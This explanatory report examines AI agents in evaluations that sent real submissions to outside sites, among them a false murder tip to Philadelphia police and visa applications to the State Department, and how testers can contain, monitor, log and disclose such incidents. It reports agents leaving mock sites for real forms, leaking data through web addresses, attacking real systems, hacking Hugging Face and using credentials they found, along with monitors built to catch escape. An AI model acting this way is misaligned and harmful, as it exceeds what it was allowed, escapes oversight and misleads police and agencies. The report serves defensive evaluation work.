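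Testers can also let the agent use live pages and filter its network traffic. A program forwards the agent's requests for pages, drops any request that sends data, and saves the dropped message for the testers to read. This would have suited the Philadelphia test, because it works on pages nobody chose in advance. But an agent could still send data inside a web address, as agents did on the German wiki. The filter also stops the agent after page one of most multi-page forms, because the server doesn't send page two until it receives the first page's answers.

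A closed network gives the strongest guarantee, and both mock sites and recordings can run inside one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) recommends this for cybersecurity tests, with an outside connection only to the model itself and a check of the setup before every evaluation. In one earlier test, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*.

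Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, but the claim of no access would be false, and an agent that believed it might mistake real websites for fake ones. Correcting that belief may not be enough, though. When Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them. Its task was to carry out a cyberattack, so this is weak evidence about how an agent would treat a web form.

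### When the mock page fails

The visa applications reached the State Department because the agents could leave the mock site. Anthropic's agents submitted 19 of the 20 in August. If a practice form doesn't load, the real one is an obvious substitute, and anyone can open it. In its guidance that same month, Anthropic warned that when a target is offline, agents "will often look for other ways to complete a challenge", and told cybersecurity testers to confirm beforehand that each task was possible.

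Cross reports that either the mock page failed to load or the model closed it, so checking the page before the test would not have been enough. The program running the test should keep checking throughout the run, and end it if the page disappears or the agent requests an address outside the mock site. Asking the agent to stop in these cases is still worthwhile, but it leaves the decision to the agent.

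When an agent stops at a broken page, testers should discard the run instead of marking it as a failure. This matters most in training, where an agent that scores zero for stopping may learn to look for a way round the page. Anthropic found that training tasks that allow or require cheating contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. During a month-long freeze in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems that included broken tasks.

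### What a test loses by leaving the live web

A mock site contains only the difficulties its builders thought of. Real sites change their layouts without notice, save text before anyone presses a button, and label the final button "Continue". An agent that stops correctly 1,000 times on the same mock visa form may have learned only where that form ends. It may also recognise the site as a test and take more care than it would elsewhere.

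Testers can recover some of this realism by letting an agent read live pages but submit only to mock ones, provided the network blocks submissions to the live pages. They can also ask a website's owner for a test form that sends its messages to the testers. This takes more effort than picking pages at random, but the people who run the site then know about the test and have agreed to it.

### Anthropic's new monitoring

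Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. In August it announced a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Blocking an action before it runs is the right way to stop a form submission, but this classifier was designed to detect something else. The Philadelphia agent hadn't escaped, and Anthropic had deliberately given it internet access. According to police quoted by Novaknown, Anthropic shut down that test on 28 September, the day it found the tip.

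Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". It moved some public tests offline, stopped running others, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It also built new monitoring tools that, in its own tests, blocked every case described in its October report. Anthropic is also changing Claude's training, but acknowledges that training alone isn't enough yet.

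Switching off internet access is the more dependable of these measures, because it works even if nobody has foreseen the harmful action. But it covers only evaluations. Rijo notes that Claude also has internet access in some training environments, which Anthropic is still reviewing, and customers' agents need the live web to be useful.

The test of the new tools is weak evidence that they would catch new cases, because the people who built them probably already knew the cases used. It was still worth doing, since tools that missed known cases would be useless. Even if the tools caught all 20 of 20 unrelated, unfamiliar cases, their true miss rate could be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Anthropic hasn't said how many cases it used, and 20 visa applications from similar runs would provide little more evidence than one.

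The result doesn't measure false alarms, because a tool that blocked every action would also have passed. As with a policy checker, even a low rate of false alarms could produce more mistaken stops than correct ones, and staff may then dismiss real warnings. Anthropic has had this problem with its training environments, where human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false positives.

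Anthropic's continuing review of old transcripts could provide a better test. The company could run the unchanged tools on each new incident it finds, then publish how many incidents they block and how many ordinary runs they interrupt.

### Eighty-one days

The table shows how long it took for news of the tip to reach the police.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The agent submits the tip | 0 |
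| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its logs and ends the test | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 8 October | The two meet, and officers find the tip in their records | 82 |
| 9 October | Anthropic and the police make it public | 83 |

Bot Mutiny notes that the police, TechCrunch and the BBC date the notice to 7 October, while Anthropic wrote in its report that it shared the finding on 8 October.

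The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident. The company spent most of that time finding the tip. The transcript review that began in July looked first for break-ins, and a search for those could easily miss a polite message to the police. The search The Next Web describes also covered 481 million transcripts, too many to read by hand.

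The last nine days are harder to defend. Anthropic says it told the police as soon as it had finished its technical review. It may have needed that review to explain the tip, but it could have warned the police on 28 September with a two-line message that gave the date and text of the submission and asked officers to disregard it. The delay could have mattered if a detective had been working from the tip.

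The State Department waited longer to hear about its first application. Anthropic contacted the department on 8 October, more than four months after the application in May, according to a department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

Other kinds of agent activity can also be discovered late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know until a week later.

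### What the logs have to contain

A reviewer looking for unwanted submissions needs a log of the requests the browser sent, because the agent's transcript may show only a click on a numbered element. The log should record each request's time, address, data sent and server reply. The reviewer can then list every outside organisation that received data from a test, without guessing in advance what kind of harm to look for.

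Attributing the submission means linking that request to a particular run, along with the model, the instructions and the network address the request came from. The recipient usually has only the network address and the time. Philadelphia's police could not trace the tip to Anthropic by themselves.

To withdraw a submission, the developer needs its exact text and any reference number from the confirmation page, since many booking systems won't cancel without that number. Some recipients can't delete what they received. A police department, for example, may have to keep a false tip in the case file and attach a note explaining it.

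Logs also have to be kept long enough to investigate incidents discovered months later. Curi and colleagues say Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September, by which time a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had no record of the May visa application. Storing test data for a long time is cheap and fairly harmless, but a consumer product's logs would contain every diagnosis and home address that users had their agents type into a form. A developer could keep the web address and time of each request for a year but delete the contents sooner, unless someone complains.

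Outsiders may need access to the logs too. US congressman Greg Casar told OpenAI that its answers about the July incidents were "insufficient" because it had not released the logs he asked for. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure but told TechCrunch that it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification".

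### Defences on the receiving site

A website's owner can't assume that agents' developers will take any of these precautions. The Philadelphia police's spam filter caught the false tip, but a filter can only check the message itself. A short, vague tip with no name or phone number could be an agent's mistake or a frightened witness's report. A stricter filter would catch more false tips but also more real ones. The false tip sat in the spam folder for 81 days, which suggests that a real one could wait there just as long.

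Identity checks cause much bigger problems for some sites than for others. Visa applicants have to identify themselves anyway, so the State Department could require a code sent to the applicant's phone before accepting a form. This would cause some inconvenience, and people without a phone would need help. On a tip line, the same check would deter anonymous witnesses, and an agent with access to its user's messages could still enter the code.

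A third option is to label agent traffic. An agent's developer can add a line to each request identifying it as automated, and can sign the request cryptographically so that others can't forge the label. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard published in 2024, defines a way to sign requests. A site could then send labelled submissions to a separate queue, or reply that it accepts tips only from people. Many forms save only what the visitor typed, so a site that wants to search for agent submissions later would have to store the label with each message.

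Labels depend on honest developers, so they would do little against someone who wanted to flood a tip line. They are much more useful for accidents. Anthropic had no reason to hide its test traffic, and if a label had been stored with each message, the police could have searched for every one its agents had sent. A signature shows which company's agent sent a form, but not whether a person asked the agent to send it. A site that rejected all labelled traffic would shut out a blind user who relies on an agent to fill in forms, and would give other users a reason to prefer agents without labels.

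### Demands for disclosure

OpenAI made its own disclosures a month before Anthropic's report. On 5 September 2026 it acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the wiki episode and, according to SiliconANGLE, promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. In a statement quoted by Calcalist, the company said the industry "does not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment. Later that month it released six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to Anderson. Cross writes that OpenAI's agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites of the Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. One agent reportedly used credentials it had found online to reach Census Bureau data.

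Companies have sometimes disclosed incidents only after outsiders prompted them. OpenAI's acknowledgement came a day after outside researchers published their findings. According to Bot Mutiny, Google disclosed only after the Wall Street Journal approached it that Gemini had guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May.

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's report the day it came out with a statement that Curi and colleagues reproduce in full. The task force requires AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, remedy the harm, cooperate with law enforcement and put safeguards in place, a process it calls "not optional".

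The demand's legal force is doubtful. The task force cited no law and announced no penalty, and Curi and colleagues point out that it left enforcement unclear. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, but such memorandums often aren't legally binding, and this one could hardly bind a company that never signed it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on 29 September the vice president was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The demand also came before the task force formally adopted its charter, which *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) dates to mid-October.

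Companies may comply anyway. One of the task force's co-chairs also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and few AI developers would want a public dispute with the White House. By mid-November, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force was also urging agencies to encourage reporting by limiting the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents.

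A lighter penalty makes it less risky to report an incident, but a company has to find the incident first. The October statement demands immediate disclosure but not a search of old transcripts, so a company that never looked could comply by reporting nothing. The statement also doesn't define an incident. A false murder tip surely qualifies, but a test agent's request for a quote from a removal firm might not, even if the firm turned away a customer because of it.
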